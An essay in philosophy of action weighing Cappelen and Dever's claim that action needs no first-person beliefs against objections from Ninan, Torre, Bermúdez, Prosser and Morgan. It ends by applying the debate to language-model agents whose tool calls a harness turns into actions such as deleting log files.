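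R is an ordinary label on the map, but the routine treats it specially. Suppose an engineer swapped Robbie's label with that of a second robot across the room. Robbie would choose the book nearest to the other robot and plan a route from the other robot's position, while turning its own wheels. Something in the design connects R with Robbie's motors, much as Millikan's self-name connects with its owner's know-how. So this version of Robbie is a good counterexample to the indexical claim but not to the self-representation claim.

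Cappelen and Dever have a simpler version that avoids this problem. If some of Robbie's appendages are fixed in place, Robbie only has to track other objects and start moving when one of them reaches certain coordinates. The appendages are at those coordinates, but nothing in Robbie represents that. The programmers rely on the appendages staying put. If somebody moved Robbie a metre to the left, it would grasp at empty air, but until then it would work without representing itself.

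### The fallacy of overrepresentation

Perry wrote in 1998 that to press the buttons on a fax machine he had to move his fingers a certain distance in a certain direction from himself, and so had to know where the buttons were relative to him. Cappelen and Dever would say the second claim doesn't follow from the first. They call the mistake the overrepresentation fallacy, which is assuming that an agent must mentally represent something because the agent's success depends on being rightly related to it.

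They illustrate it with a baseball player catching a fly ball. The player has to run so that the tangent of the ball's apparent angle of elevation changes at a constant rate. A little school physics explains why. Ignore air resistance and the player's height, and suppose that the ball leaves the bat with upward speed v and horizontal speed u. It lands after T = 2v/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its height after t seconds is ½gt(T − t). For a player already standing where it will land, its distance along the ground is u(T − t). If θ is the angle of elevation, then:

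tan θ = ½gt(T − t) / u(T − t) = gt / 2u

The tangent therefore grows at the constant rate g/2u. If a player stands still, the tangent grows faster and faster when the player is too close to the batter, and its growth slows when the player is too far back. A player who runs in a way that keeps the rate constant will arrive where the ball comes down.

Few baseball players have any beliefs about the derivatives of tangents. Cappelen and Dever say that players don't need tacit beliefs about them either, or even representations of them in some unconscious part of the brain. Something in the physical link between a player's mental states and his movements only has to be sensitive to the rate at which the tangent changes. The same applies to an agent's location. An agent with arms of limited length has to be in the right place to grasp something, but it doesn't follow that it has to represent where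 it is.

This is a good objection to Perry's inference, but it can't show that people lack such representations. A defender of the first person could also reply that the fielder relies on an angle measured at his own eye, so what he sees depends on his position even if he has no beliefs about it. Robbie's map is less open to this reply because its coordinates do not depend on where Robbie is.

Cappelen and Dever suspect a good deal of ordinary human action is impersonal too, although they admit this is an armchair guess. People twitch a finger without planning how or keeping track of where the finger is. Cappelen and Dever think skill lets us do more things in this direct way, so an experienced driver whose car skids simply corrects its course.

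### Corporations

Some agents without first-person beliefs may already exist. In *Acting Without Me*, Cappelen and Dever argue that corporations can act but have no *de se* (first-person) states, so action doesn't require such states. Apple announces a new iPhone because it wants a larger market share and believes the announcement will help. Its attitudes needn't match those of its staff. In one of their examples, every member of Apple's board secretly wants the price of the iPhone to go up, but each wrongly thinks the others hate him and will vote against whatever he supports. They therefore all vote for a price cut, and Apple cuts the price.

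Cappelen and Dever consider several theories of *de se* (first-person) states to show that corporations have none. If first-person thought means locating things around oneself, Apple doesn't have it, since it isn't clear that Apple is anywhere. If first-person thought serves to guide one's body towards objects, Apple doesn't have it either, since it has no body in any normal sense. Other philosophers connect the first person with special ways of finding out about oneself, such as introspection. Apple may well learn about its own profits differently from how it learns about Google's, but it could still act on the figure if it had to read it in the *Wall Street Journal*.

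These arguments work better against theories based on bodies and perception than against the simpler thought that a company has to distinguish its own bank balance from its competitors'. Gjelsvik holds that whatever an agent does intentionally has a first-person content, but he allows that this content may be plural or collective, depending on the agent. On his view, a company could act on a thought about what "we" are doing. Cappelen and Dever reply to worries of this sort by imagining a company whose policy is never to keep track of information about itself. It could still know which materials iPhones require, want iPhones to sell, and buy the materials cheaply, though presumably somebody else would have to check that it could pay.

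Cappelen and Dever argue that companies really act and don't merely do things. They point out that we praise and blame companies, and explain what they do by their reasons. A company can fire someone unfairly, but a refrigerator can't lower its temperature unfairly. They then consider features that might set human action apart, such as usually knowing what we are doing without observing it. But Apple, they say, might learn that Samsung is releasing a phone by attending Samsung's press conference, and it doesn't normally learn of its own releases that way. They also note that if we had discovered that each of us is a kind of corporation, with tiny employees inside pulling on our tendons, we would hardly have concluded that nobody ever acts.

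The tiny employees also help answer the most natural objection, that Apple acts only because its staff do, and its staff have first-person beliefs. Cappelen and Dever reply that anyone who says this concedes that Apple itself can act without such beliefs. The objector also gives up what made Perry's case persuasive, which was that the shopper's change of behaviour seemed to require a new belief in the shopper. It would be baffling to be told that a gnome in his arm had acquired the belief instead. And if the gnomes can be little computers, or the company's staff can all be robots, there may be no first-person beliefs at all.

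Cappelen and Dever discuss a weakness in their own argument from corporations. They need corporate action to be so much like human action that nobody can dismiss it as a sham. But the closer the likeness, the easier it is to say that corporations have *de se* states too, in whatever sense people do. They don't accept that the likeness implies this, because they think human action doesn't require such states either. They say that if they are wrong about this, they could settle for the conclusion that there is no substantive difference between having *de se* states and lacking them. The Impersonal Incompleteness Claim would then be empty, whereas they set out to prove it false.

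## Two agents with the same beliefs who act differently: objections and replies

François and Anais both believe that François is about to be shot, and both want him to survive, but only François ducks. Cappelen and Dever say that he ducks because *François ducks* is an action he can perform and Anais can't. Some critics reply that the two have more similar abilities than this suggests. Others argue that no list of impersonal attitudes could explain why anybody ducks.

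### Curling up is something both people can do

Dilip Ninan objects to the way Cappelen and Dever describe actions. In his version of the bear case, A and B both think that a bear is attacking A. A curls up in a ball and B runs away. If we describe what A does as *A curls up*, we can say that B doesn't do it because he can't. But both of them can perform the ordinary action of curling up, so a difference in ability doesn't explain why only A performs it. Ninan thinks it would be absurd to avoid the problem by denying that two agents can ever perform the same action.

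Ninan relies on the principle that if certain beliefs and desires explain why one agent did something, another agent who has them will do it too, other things being equal. Cappelen and Dever reply that whether such a principle holds depends on how we sort actions into types, and that none holds for every type. Even if A and B share all their beliefs and desires, A may do something dangerous when B doesn't, because B may be in a safer place. Ninan expects that if A performs *A curls up*, a B with the same beliefs and desires will perform *B curls up*. Cappelen and Dever instead expect two agents with the same beliefs, desires and available actions to both perform *A curls up*. They think this is enough regularity for everyday psychology.

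People who believe that a bear is attacking them do tend to curl up, and a theory of action should allow for that generalization. Cappelen and Dever say in a note that theirs does. We can group agents by what they believe and want while leaving out who the agent is. This puts A, who thinks a bear is attacking A, with C, who thinks a bear is attacking C. Both will probably curl up. But an observer makes this grouping, using knowledge of who holds each belief and whom it concerns. If C has forgotten his own name and reads that a bear is attacking C, he belongs in the group but may well not curl up. The pattern holds for people who aren't confused about who they are, and Ninan's side will say it holds because they have first-person beliefs.

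The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an intention might also be simply *to curl up*, with no subject, rather than *that A curl up* or *that I curl up*. A would then have an intention that B lacks, so their attitudes would differ, but it would remain open whether the difference was first-personal. Morgan thinks that, on the face of it, an intention to donate to Oxfam is an intention that I donate. Millikan would presumably disagree, since she noted that people talking to themselves think "And now to bed".

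### Susan and David's motor cortex

Stephan Torre objects with a case that removes the difference in ability between the two agents. David's trousers catch fire while Susan is standing nearby. He stops, drops and rolls, and she runs for the extinguisher. Now suppose that, unknown to Susan, a wireless link connects her neurons to David's motor cortex, so that she too can perform *David stops, drops and rolls*. She has the same impersonal beliefs and desires as David, and they give her the same reason to perform it. The inventory model predicts that she will make him roll, but she doesn't. Torre concludes that an agent also needs a first-personal belief that the action is available to her.

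Cappelen and Dever accept that the case is possible. They point out that even if explaining David's action required mentioning a first-person belief, explaining other actions might not. But they would rather not concede that David's action requires it, so they attack the idea behind Torre's conclusion, which they call Control. Control is the claim that to perform an action, an agent must believe that she can perform it.

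They think Control is plainly false. Someone halfway through an ultramarathon may be quite sure that she can't finish, yet keep running and finish. She runs because she wants to finish, and running is the way to do it. They add two runners who keep running despite their strange philosophical views. After reading a lot of Quine, one no longer believes any claims about what is possible, including claims about what she can do. The other has concluded that there are no events and therefore that nobody ever runs.

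Next they change Torre's case so that David doesn't believe he can roll either. They say he and Susan now match in all their attitudes, including the first-personal ones, and the two also match in their abilities. He still rolls and she still calls for help. If this is possible, first-person beliefs don't explain the difference, and theories of action that include such beliefs also leave it unexplained.

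This reply overlooks a difference between David and Susan. In Torre's story, David would say "My pants are on fire" and Susan would say "Your pants are on fire". Taking away David's belief about his abilities leaves that difference in place. To make the two match completely, we would also have to suppose that David doesn't think of the burning pants as his own, and then it is much less obvious that he would roll. This difference was in the case from the start, so it doesn't fit Cappelen and Dever's complaint that their opponents agree to a case and then always find some further first-personal difference in it.

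They also admit that "a mystery still remains", because nothing they have said so far explains why David uses an ability he doesn't think he has while Susan fails to use one she doesn't think she has. They suggest that the difference is habit. Babies flail about, discover some of the things they can do, and become disposed to do more of them, without forming any beliefs about it. Of two people who can wiggle their ears, only the one who habitually does so wiggles them when it would help. Susan isn't in the practice of controlling other people's bodies, so it never occurs to her to try. They note that her failure would be more puzzling if she were a practising magician.

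They compare this with two executives who both tell their assistants "Win the race!" One assistant can make his boss run but not skip, and the other can make hers skip but not run. So one executive runs down the course and the other skips, although they gave the same order and neither knows what he or she can do. This illustrates well how identical attitudes can lead to different actions, but it doesn't help with Susan, because the two assistants have different abilities and Torre designed the case to exclude such differences.

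That leaves habit as the explanation. David may never have been on fire, so the relevant habit is presumably a general one of moving his own body when he has reason to. But Susan has that habit too. Habit can explain why only David rolls only if his habit responds to intentions about David and hers responds to intentions about Susan. Each of them then has a way of thinking of one particular person that leads directly to action, which is very close to Millikan's active self-name. Appealing to habit might therefore let Cappelen and Dever avoid the indexical claim, but only by conceding something like the self-representation claim for cases like this one.

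Habit also doesn't explain why Susan could presumably try the link at once, without practice, if somebody told her about it. A new belief would then do for her what habit does for David. Cappelen and Dever can allow this, since they deny only that such a belief is always necessary, but they don't say when using an ability requires one. Susan is also an exception to the regularity they offered Ninan, because she and David have the same impersonal attitudes and available actions but act differently.

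A broader objection is that the inventory model violates two principles of action explanation and so can't explain any intentional bodily action, even François's. On this view, an agent needs an element of identification to be motivated to act, and only indexical beliefs contain it. Millikan would deny that only indexical beliefs contain it, because the self-name she describes identifies its bearer without being indexical. Even if the objection defeats the inventory model, Cappelen and Dever offered it as only one of many, so their other examples would need separate refutations. Herman, for example, shuts the door to protect Nora and has no belief about himself in which anyone needs to be identified.

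### François might think he is someone else

José Luis Bermúdez argues directly for the claim that Cappelen and Dever reject. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Understanding 'I'*, a review of his book of that title, set out three premises, which come to this:

1. A set of attitudes doesn't correctly reconstruct an agent's practical reasoning if someone could have all of them and not perform the action.
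2. Someone who has every attitude in an impersonal explanation still won't act if she believes that she is not the person it refers to.
3. For any impersonal explanation, someone could have every attitude in it and believe that she is not that person.

Every impersonal explanation is therefore incomplete. François, for instance, could have every attitude on the impersonal list, think that he himself is somebody else, and stay where he is.

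The second premise assumes that an impersonal explanation always refers to the agent, but the explanation of why Herman closed the door refers only to Nora. Morgan points out in *Temporal indexicals are essential* that the premise then has the odd consequence that Herman won't close the door if he believes, as he should, that he isn't Nora.

Bermúdez could say that the explanation leaves out a step, because wanting Nora to be safe will move Herman only if it makes him want to close the door himself. Morgan questions this. People make a fist by tensing muscles in the arm without wanting to tense them, because unconscious processes determine how they do it. Perhaps such processes can also turn Herman's desire about Nora into a movement of his hand. It also isn't obvious that every intention is about what the agent will do. In Morgan's example, someone intends that the birds in the garden have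 enough food, while hoping that there are already enough worms for them. If there are, he does nothing and his intention is still satisfied. Morgan claims only that Bermúdez hasn't ruled out the possibility that people can act directly on such attitudes.

Millikan's view casts doubt on the third premise. If François's desire to duck represents him by his active self-name, he can hardly believe that he isn't the person he is thinking of. Morgan notes that this desire would count as impersonal if self-names aren't indexical.

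The first premise is too strong. Alex picks up a glass because she wants water and believes there is some in the glass. She could have had the same belief and desire while tied to her chair, but that doesn't make the explanation a bad one. Cappelen and Dever say that explanations of action assume normal conditions, so Bermúdez would have to show that being mistaken about who one is always counts as normal. They see no reason to think it does. They parody his argument by pointing out that Alex wouldn't lift the glass if she believed that doing so would cause everyone on earth to be tortured. By Bermúdez's reasoning, any explanation that doesn't mention torture is incomplete, so beliefs about torture would be essential to action too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that amending the first premise to exclude everything that might stop an agent from acting would also exclude the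 belief that one is somebody else.

The parody isn't a perfect match. A belief about torture gives Alex a strong reason to leave the glass alone, which outweighs her thirst. François's belief that he is somebody else gives him no reason to stay on his feet, but it keeps him from connecting his wish that François survive with ducking. Bermúdez illustrates this with another example, asking why someone would go to collect a raffle prize if it had never occurred to him that he might have won it. Cappelen and Dever reply that it may never have occurred to Alex that lifting a glass could cause torture, and she lifts it anyway. But Alex doesn't need to consider torture to see the point of lifting a glass, while the winner who has never thought of himself as a possible winner sees no point in going anywhere. Their better reply is that people aren't built to ask whether the hands they see are their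 own. An agent might likewise be built not to ask whether its name is its own, like François in the world with the helpful god. Bermúdez explains well why people who don't realise they have won a raffle stay at home, but he hasn't shown that every possible agent would.

### Prosser's regress

Prosser (2015) argues in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?* that agents need information about their surroundings in a particular form to act. He agrees with Cappelen and Dever that neither indexicality itself nor any special kind of content is essential to action.

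Prosser imagines a creature that lives on a line and catches food by shooting out its tongue when an item is one metre away. Any other creature would normally have to find out where both the food and the hunter are to know when the hunter should strike. The hunter only has to detect its distance from the food, for example from how long an echo takes to return. Seeing its own reflection would add nothing useful. He calls such a representation first-person redundant because, although it concerns a relation to the thinker, she doesn't need to represent herself separately to use it. For example, someone who sees a cup on her left doesn't compare its position with her own.

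His argument uses two forms of representation with the same content:

- R(S, o): S stands in relation R to the object o, with S explicitly represented ("o is to S's left")
- R({S}, o): the same, but with the representation of S redundant ("o is to the left")

Suppose I am S and have only the first kind of representation, R₁(S, o). Prosser says that I am then in the same position as anyone else who wants S to reach o. I would have to make S move, which would require knowing how I am related to S. If I represent this as R₂(S, S), I am still in the same position as everyone else, and I need a third representation of how I can act on S. The series stops only when I reach a representation of the second kind, such as R₂({S}, S).

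The questionable step is the claim that people with the same representations are in the same position. Suppose a second robot has exactly the same map as Robbie the Robot, with the same label "R" at the same coordinates. Robbie's program is still wired to turn Robbie's wheels, so Robbie doesn't need to work out how to act on R. The regress ends there because no further representation is needed.

Prosser might answer that when Robbie's program subtracts one position from another, it obtains a quantity such as "two metres ahead", which controls the wheels and doesn't refer to any robot. He uses "representation" broadly, for any mental state that we can usefully interpret as having content. If this quantity counts as a representation, then Robbie has a first-person redundant representation after all. But this wouldn't support the indexical claim, since the representation wouldn't involve any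 symbol for Robbie, and Prosser says that egocentric words like "left" and "near" are not indexicals.

He restricts his thesis to a class of actions that human beings commonly perform, because a god might act without such states, just by specifying how the world should be. The class is wider than it may seem, since even someone who moved things by telekinesis would need to direct her will at one object rather than another. If the wrong one moved, she would have been mistaken about how she was related to the objects.

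Prosser also warns that a good explanation of an action can leave out beliefs the agent relied on. He once travelled to London because he had been invited to speak there and wanted to give the talk, and this explains the trip without mentioning the many beliefs he relied on along the way. Likewise, we may be able to explain why Herman closed the door without mentioning any thought about himself, even though, to grasp the handle, he had to be aware of where it was relative to him. Cappelen and Dever can answer that the Impersonal Incompleteness Claim is about explanations. But they also say that an agent need not have any first-personal representations, and a good explanation that omits such representations is weak evidence for that claim.

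### Why "now" may be different

Morgan thinks sceptics may be right about "I" but are wrong about "now". Morgan first argued for this by rewriting Bermúdez's premises to be about the time of the action instead of the agent. If an explanation of an action includes no "now"-thought, someone might have every attitude in the explanation and still not act, because they believe that now is not the time those attitudes refer to.

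The replies to Bermúdez, such as Millikan's self-name, don't carry over easily to "now". If "now" expresses the same mental item whenever a person uses it, that item refers to whatever time she has the thought, such as 3 pm when she thinks it at 3 pm, which makes it an indexical. If it expresses a different item each time, those items can't be names, since a thinker can use a name again. Nor can a stable disposition link them to action, because each occurs only once. It would also be unclear how each item came to refer to its own moment, unless it did so by occurring then. Millikan accepts this last explanation when she compares the time of a thought to a scale drawing, but Morgan calls anything that refers in this way a temporal indexical.

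The counterpart of Herman's desire about Nora would be a desire to go to a meeting at some time or other. Few of our desires are that unspecific about time, and even with such a desire, something has to determine when to go. Unconscious processes can learn which movements close a door because the same movements work repeatedly. Morgan doesn't see how they could learn that setting off at 3 pm on a particular date is a way of going at some time or other, since that moment never recurs.

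This version keeps Bermúdez's first premise, so it still faces the problem about people who are tied to chairs. In *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, Morgan gives an argument that doesn't depend on that premise. Whenever someone acts intentionally, we can ask why that person acted when others didn't, and why she acted then and not a few minutes earlier or later. Morgan thinks these questions must have answers, though the answers may be thin, such as that a man is juggling simply because he wanted to.

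In an example from Ofra Magidor, Ofra intends that Oxfam receive a donation, and reaches into her pocket for a banknote. Ofra is the one who gives because the intention is hers, and one person's actions never express another person's intentions. Morgan tests this with a case in which he takes remote control of an unconscious person's body and uses it to shoot the President. He says that he would be the killer and the other person would have done nothing, just as a Ferrari isn't the agent when its driver accelerates.

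An intention belongs to one agent but can last through many moments, so its owner has to choose when to act but never which agent to act through. Suppose Morgan does a physiotherapy exercise at 12.03, having intended all morning to do it at some point. That intention can't explain why he acted at 12.03 rather than earlier, because he also had it at 11 and at noon. An intention to exercise *at 12.03* would explain the timing only if he knew that it was 12.03. That seems to leave an intention to exercise now.

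Cappelen and Dever discuss only cases about agents, so if Morgan is right, they haven't refuted every interesting connection between indexicals and action. But Morgan assumes that one of the agent's attitudes has to explain when the agent acts. Suppose a man resolves to get up when the kettle whistles, and it whistles at 12.03. He gets up then because he heard the whistle. Morgan could say that the man must have heard it as whistling now, but Perry and Millikan both deny that perception has to contain an indexical. If they are right, the whistle might just trigger the movement, and the time it sounded would explain when he got up.

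### Two copies of one model

The two copies of one language model, copy A on server A and copy B on server B, have the same report about server B's full disk and the same instructions. If word choice involves no randomness, their outputs are also identical. If the copies have beliefs and desires, nothing inside them distinguishes one copy's from the other's, so they match more closely than A and B did when the bear attacked. The effect on the servers depends on the content of the shared output and on how each harness handles it.

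| Output of both copies | Result on A's side | Result on B's side |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old logs, no server named | A's logs disappear | B's logs disappear |
| Delete old logs on B; A's harness has no access to B | The harness alerts an engineer | B's logs disappear |
| Delete old logs on B; A's harness has access to B | A's harness also sends the deletion to B | B's logs disappear |

Ninan's objection fails in the second row. Each system can delete the logs on its own machine, but only B's does. We can explain this fully without citing any difference between the copies, because both asked for a deletion on B and only B's harness could carry it out. His principle holds in the first row, where both systems do the same thing, but A loses its logs for no reason. Identical inputs are enough only when the same request is right for both copies.

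The third row is Torre's case, with a different outcome. Suppose A's harness has a password for server B that appears in neither copy's input. Copy A's request goes through anyway, as if Susan had made David roll, because the harness checks its permissions and not the model's beliefs. Torre is right that an agent may fail to use an ability it has no information about. If a model chooses from a list of tools in its input, it is unlikely to call one that isn't on the list. But both copies have the same list, so the list can't explain a difference between them. The copies are like the two executives, who gave the same order to different assistants.

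Whether Bermúdez's objection succeeds depends on what the copies are told to do. Suppose an engineer adds "You are not running on server B" to both inputs. If the copies are told to request a deletion wherever a disk is full, a copy that follows its instructions will still make the request, because the added sentence gives it no reason not to. If they are told to look after only their own servers, neither copy will make the request, and B will stay full. So a false belief about which agent it is can stop an agent from acting, but only if its reasons for acting depend on which agent it is.

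Prosser is right that explicit identification has to end somewhere. At some point, a program has to run a command on the machine it is on without first looking up which machine that is. Here, that program is the harness. The request names server B explicitly, and the harness compares that name with its own machine's name and runs the deletion, so copy B doesn't also need to represent how it is related to B. To turn this point into a requirement on what an agent represents, Prosser would have to count the harness as part of the agent.

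Morgan's objection about time is the strongest. If someone delivers the report an hour late but unchanged, the copies make the same requests and the logs disappear an hour later. The model needs no belief about the time, because the delivery time and the harness, which runs each request on arrival, explain when the logs disappear. But suppose the instruction is to delete the logs at 03:00, and no scheduler wakes the copies at that hour. They then have to wait and choose the moment themselves, so their input has to change as the hour approaches, for example through a series of clock readings. "03:00" isn't an indexical, but seeing it helps only if the model treats the latest reading as the current time.

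## How a harness turns a language model's output into an action

In the cases of servers A and B, the model only requested a deletion, and the harness determined which machine lost its logs. AI companies' guides for programmers show how much else the harness determines. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for people who build software on its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract in which the programmer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model chooses when to request one.

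### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a programmer gives an agent a tool for deleting files so that it can clear old logs from a server. She writes a definition of the tool, with a name, a description in plain English and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's service inserts this definition into the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement for that company's models, and adds that the definitions use up part of the limited amount of text a model can take in. The model therefore reads a definition of the tool but never receives the program that deletes the files.

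When the time comes to remove the log for March, the model might produce this (an invented call, slightly simplified):

```
{
  "id": "call_7f3a",
  "name": "delete_file",
  "input": { "path": "logs/march.log" }
}
```

The identifier distinguishes this call from others, the name specifies the tool, and the path specifies the file. The call does not specify who is to delete the file, and the format has no field for this. The call also omits the machine, the authority for the deletion and the time.

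The harness reads the name and arguments and checks them against the schema. If an argument is missing, it can send back an error message. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will then retry two or three times before apologising to the user. If the call matches the schema, the harness runs the function that the programmer registered under that name. The function runs on a particular computer, under a user's account and in a current directory. If that directory is `/srv/shop`, the operating system resolves `logs/march.log` to `/srv/shop/logs/march.log`. If the account doesn't have permission to delete the file, the operating system blocks the deletion.

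The harness then returns the result, labelled with the call's identifier because a model can make several calls at once. The label works like a name, referring to the same call wherever it appears, whereas the meaning of a phrase like "what you just asked for" depends on when and to whom it is said. In Anthropic's format, the result arrives in a message with the role "user", as the human's own messages do, so the roles don't reliably show who did what. The harness sends the model the entire conversation again, including the call and its result. This loop continues until the model stops for a reason other than making a call, such as having a final answer.

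Some tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's own servers, and the programmer's software usually sees the request only after the search has finished. The model still supplies only the tool's name and some input. The tool's setup determines which company's computer runs it.

### What the harness settles

A person giving the same instruction would rely on words like "I", "here" and "now" to specify the details that the call leaves open, but the harness fills them in by other means.

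| What a speaker might say | What settles it for the agent | What happens if an engineer changes it |
|---|---|---|
| "I", "my account" | The credentials under which the tool runs | The deletion succeeds for an administrator and fails for a guest |
| "here", meaning this folder | The working directory | A different `march.log` disappears |
| "here", meaning this computer | The machine on which the tool runs | The file disappears from another server |
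| "as I said earlier" | The session, meaning the earlier messages that the harness sends again | The model carries on with a different task |
| "today" | The clock reading that the harness or a tool supplies | The model may ask for a different month's log |
| "now" | The moment at which the harness runs the model, and then the call | The deletion happens earlier or later |

An engineer can change the credentials, the directory, the machine or the timing without changing the model's input. But the session and the clock reading reach the model as text, so a change in either may lead it to make a different call. In those two cases, the harness gives the model information as well as carrying out its requests.

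The invented call has no counterpart of "I", but it contains something very like "here". The path `logs/march.log` picks out a different file in each directory by a fixed rule, which Kaplan calls a character. The path also meets Millikan's stricter definition of an indexical, because the operating system uses the context to find out which file it refers to. But this doesn't show that the model has a belief about where it is, since it may have copied the path from a list of files without any information about their directory. If an engineer required complete paths and added a field for the server's name, the call would pick out the same file wherever it ran, and it still wouldn't mention the agent.

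OpenAI advises programmers to leave out any argument that their own code can fill in. If a customer has already chosen an order from a menu, the refund tool should take no arguments, and the code should supply the order number. The model's request then has no part that stands for the order, just as the bee's dance has no part that stands for nectar. This works only while the refund could apply to just one order. If the customer says she meant her other order, the model can't pass this on through the refund tool.

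### How an agent learns the date and time

A trained network contains no clock and does the same calculation whenever somebody runs it, so information about the present can reach it only as text. Programmers commonly put the date in the system prompt. An agent can also run a command that reads the computer's clock, or look at the time stamps on files. Anthropic recommends tools for anything recent, such as today's weather, because the training data cannot contain it.

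A date in the system prompt can become wrong during a task because the harness sends the same prompt at every step. An agent that starts work just before midnight may still see yesterday's date an hour later. "Today is 6 October" has the same defect as Alvin's undated postcard, since the reader has to know independently when it was written.

A model also can't detect a delay unless its input shows that time has passed. Anthropic's service sometimes pauses a long job, and the programmer resumes it by sending the conversation back. Unless she adds a new date, the model's input is the same whether she waits a second or a week. Delays can also occur between the model's call to delete a file and the deletion itself. If the harness requires a person to approve each deletion, that person determines when the file the model chose is deleted. They might approve at five o'clock a call the model made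 at noon, after another program has written something important to the file.

A tool can often handle the time without the model. OpenAI's guide includes a tool described as returning "today's horoscope", although its only argument is a star sign, so the model doesn't supply the date. The function in the sample code doesn't check the date either, and returns the same prediction about "next Tuesday" whenever it runs. The model's call would look the same if the function did check the date.

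This also helps explain how an agent without a now-belief could delete logs at 03:00 when nothing wakes it at that hour. An agent with a scheduling tool can call it at any time beforehand with the argument "03:00" and do nothing more. The scheduler compares that argument with its clock. Morgan could reply that the agent acted when it called the scheduler, and that something must explain why it did so at that moment. But the explanation may be just that the harness ran the model then, which isn't one of the agent's attitudes. An agent with no scheduling tool still has to follow a series of clock readings.

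### The harness as Millikan's consumer

Millikan calls the system that uses a representation its consumer. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkey that gives the alarm is the producer, and the one that responds is the consumer. The consumer runs into a tree at the leopard alarm, looks up at the eagle alarm and looks down at the snake alarm. These responses determine what each alarm represents, so the leopard alarm is true when running into a tree would help the monkey survive.

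A harness responds differently to a request to delete a file than to a request to read one. Millikan leaves the self out of intentions because they guide only the person who has them, and the same reason seems to apply to tool calls. A harness that serves a single agent doesn't need to identify which agent made a call. One that serves a hundred agents can tell their calls apart by the connection on which each arrives, so the call still doesn't need to name the agent that made it.

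Tool calls also resemble a grocery list, which can either direct a shopper or record what he bought. When the model produces a call, the call directs the harness. On the next round, the harness sends the call back to the model as a record of what the agent has done. Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations direct and describe at the same time. A request for a new folder comes close to this if the model also asks, in the same turn, for a file to go in it, because the file request relies on the folder request as a description of what will soon be true.

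The comparison is weaker when we ask where the harness gets its function. The monkeys' alarms and responses evolved together. For a few common tools, including those for running shell commands and editing files, Claude's training provides a rough equivalent. Anthropic trained it on thousands of successful runs with those exact schemas, and reports that Claude uses these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. A newly written tool has no such history, so only an English description and the programmer's code connect the model's request with the harness's response.

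Suppose the programmer makes a mistake, so that `delete_file` really moves files to an archive. It is more natural to describe a call to it as a request for deletion that the harness fails to carry out than as a request for archiving that it carries out correctly. This suggests that the content of the call doesn't depend on what the harness actually does. Millikan can agree, because in her theory content depends on what a consumer is supposed to do. But here the programmer decides what the harness is supposed to do. A monkey that misunderstands the leopard alarm may die, whereas a harness has no needs that deleting the right file would serve. The harness is a consumer only in a derivative sense, because it gets that role from people, who have plenty of first-person beliefs.

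The programmer may well have thought "I want this to delete files", but she had that thought before the agent existed, and it wasn't about the agent. Her thought therefore doesn't support the claim that the agent needs indexical beliefs to act.

### Stobs with very literal assistants

A harness carries out a model's tool calls much as the assistants of Stobs, the absent-minded chief executive, carry out his orders. Cappelen and Dever also imagine an unhelpful assistant who won't bring Stobs a beer unless Stobs has a belief about where the beer is in relation to himself. They conclude, as they did about the less helpful god, that the need for such a belief comes from the assistant.

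Engineers can build a harness that requires an agent to say where it is running, or one that doesn't. If the schema for deleting files requires the name of the server the agent is running on, an agent without this information will get only error messages. If the engineer removes that field, the same agent can delete files. Requiring the field may be the better design, since an agent that has to name its server is less likely to delete a file from the wrong one, but this doesn't show that an agent can't act without it.

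In case anyone objects that the assistants themselves need first-person beliefs, Cappelen and Dever give every assistant an assistant. Stobs intends that an employee, Kim Took, be fired. The first assistant decides to send an email, the second works out that this requires turning on a computer, and so on without end, so that nobody ever acts unassisted. They admit that infinite regresses are hard to assess. Software offers a simpler answer, because its chain is short. The harness passes the path to the operating system, which finds the file and sends instructions to the disk. After a few steps we reach parts that nobody would credit with beliefs of any kind. (Someone might still say that the operating system's record of the current user and directory is a sort of first-person belief, or that the harness is part of the agent, and both suggestions need separate treatment.)

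The comparison is imperfect because Stobs's assistants do more than a harness does. When Stobs says "Beer!", they find one. A harness doesn't look for anything. If there is no file at the path in the call, it reports an error, and the model has to request a list of files and try again. So the model has to do much of the tracking that Stobs leaves to his assistants, including tracking where files are relative to a directory, even if it has no body to locate them relative to.

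The harness also does more than Stobs's assistants, who don't have to remind him what he wants. He still wants his beer while they are out of the room. Perrier and Bennett (2025) point out in *Position* that language models are stateless, which means that they keep no record of one exchange when they begin the next. The harness therefore has to carry the earlier text forward. If Stobs were like a language model, his assistants would have to tell him, every time they came in, what he had wanted and what they had brought him so far.

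Perrier and Bennett draw the much stronger conclusion that agents built on language models are not normal agents. They argue that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, identifiable as the same agent from moment to moment and from one session to another, and reasonably consistent in its description and behaviour. Language model agents struggle to meet these conditions, they say, partly because several agents can run on one model. In their view, adding the earlier conversation to the input doesn't solve the problem, because the agent's apparent persistence then depends on how somebody selects and edits the text.

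The model is stateless, but a harness that stores the conversation has a state that changes with every step. If we count the two together as the agent, it does persist through a task, though in a way that others can easily interfere with. Perrier and Bennett make a better point about agents that share a model. If two sessions each produce the sentence "I'll delete it", we can't tell from the network whether "I" refers to one thing or two. The separate conversations and connections are a reason to say two. The answer makes no difference to the deletions, because neither tool call contains the word "I".

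The harness also can't give a language model the beliefs and desires that Cappelen and Dever take for granted in Stobs. He is a person, and the example removes only his beliefs about himself and his surroundings. Whether a language model has any beliefs or desires at all is controversial. The harness can delete the right file even if nothing in the request stands for the agent, but this refutes the indexical claim only if the deletion is an action, which the comparison with Stobs assumes.

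### "You are" and "I will"

Someone who thinks agents need indexical beliefs to act could point out that these systems are full of first-person and second-person language. Programmers often begin a system prompt with "You are", and the standard text that Anthropic's service adds begins "In this environment you have access to a set of tools". Models tend to reply in the first person. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude writes "I'll check the current weather in San Francisco for you" and then calls a weather tool.

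When Claude writes "I'll check" and then calls a weather tool, the harness fetches the weather in response to the call alone. But the sentence may help cause the call, because a language model produces its output in order and each piece depends on what came before. To find out, we would have to prevent the model from writing the sentence and see whether it still made the call.

Anthropic offers a setting that forces the model to use a tool by starting its response with the call, so that no explanation can come first, even if the user asks for one. Anthropic reports that testing has shown this "should not reduce performance", which suggests that a model can use a tool properly without first writing an explanation of what it is about to do.

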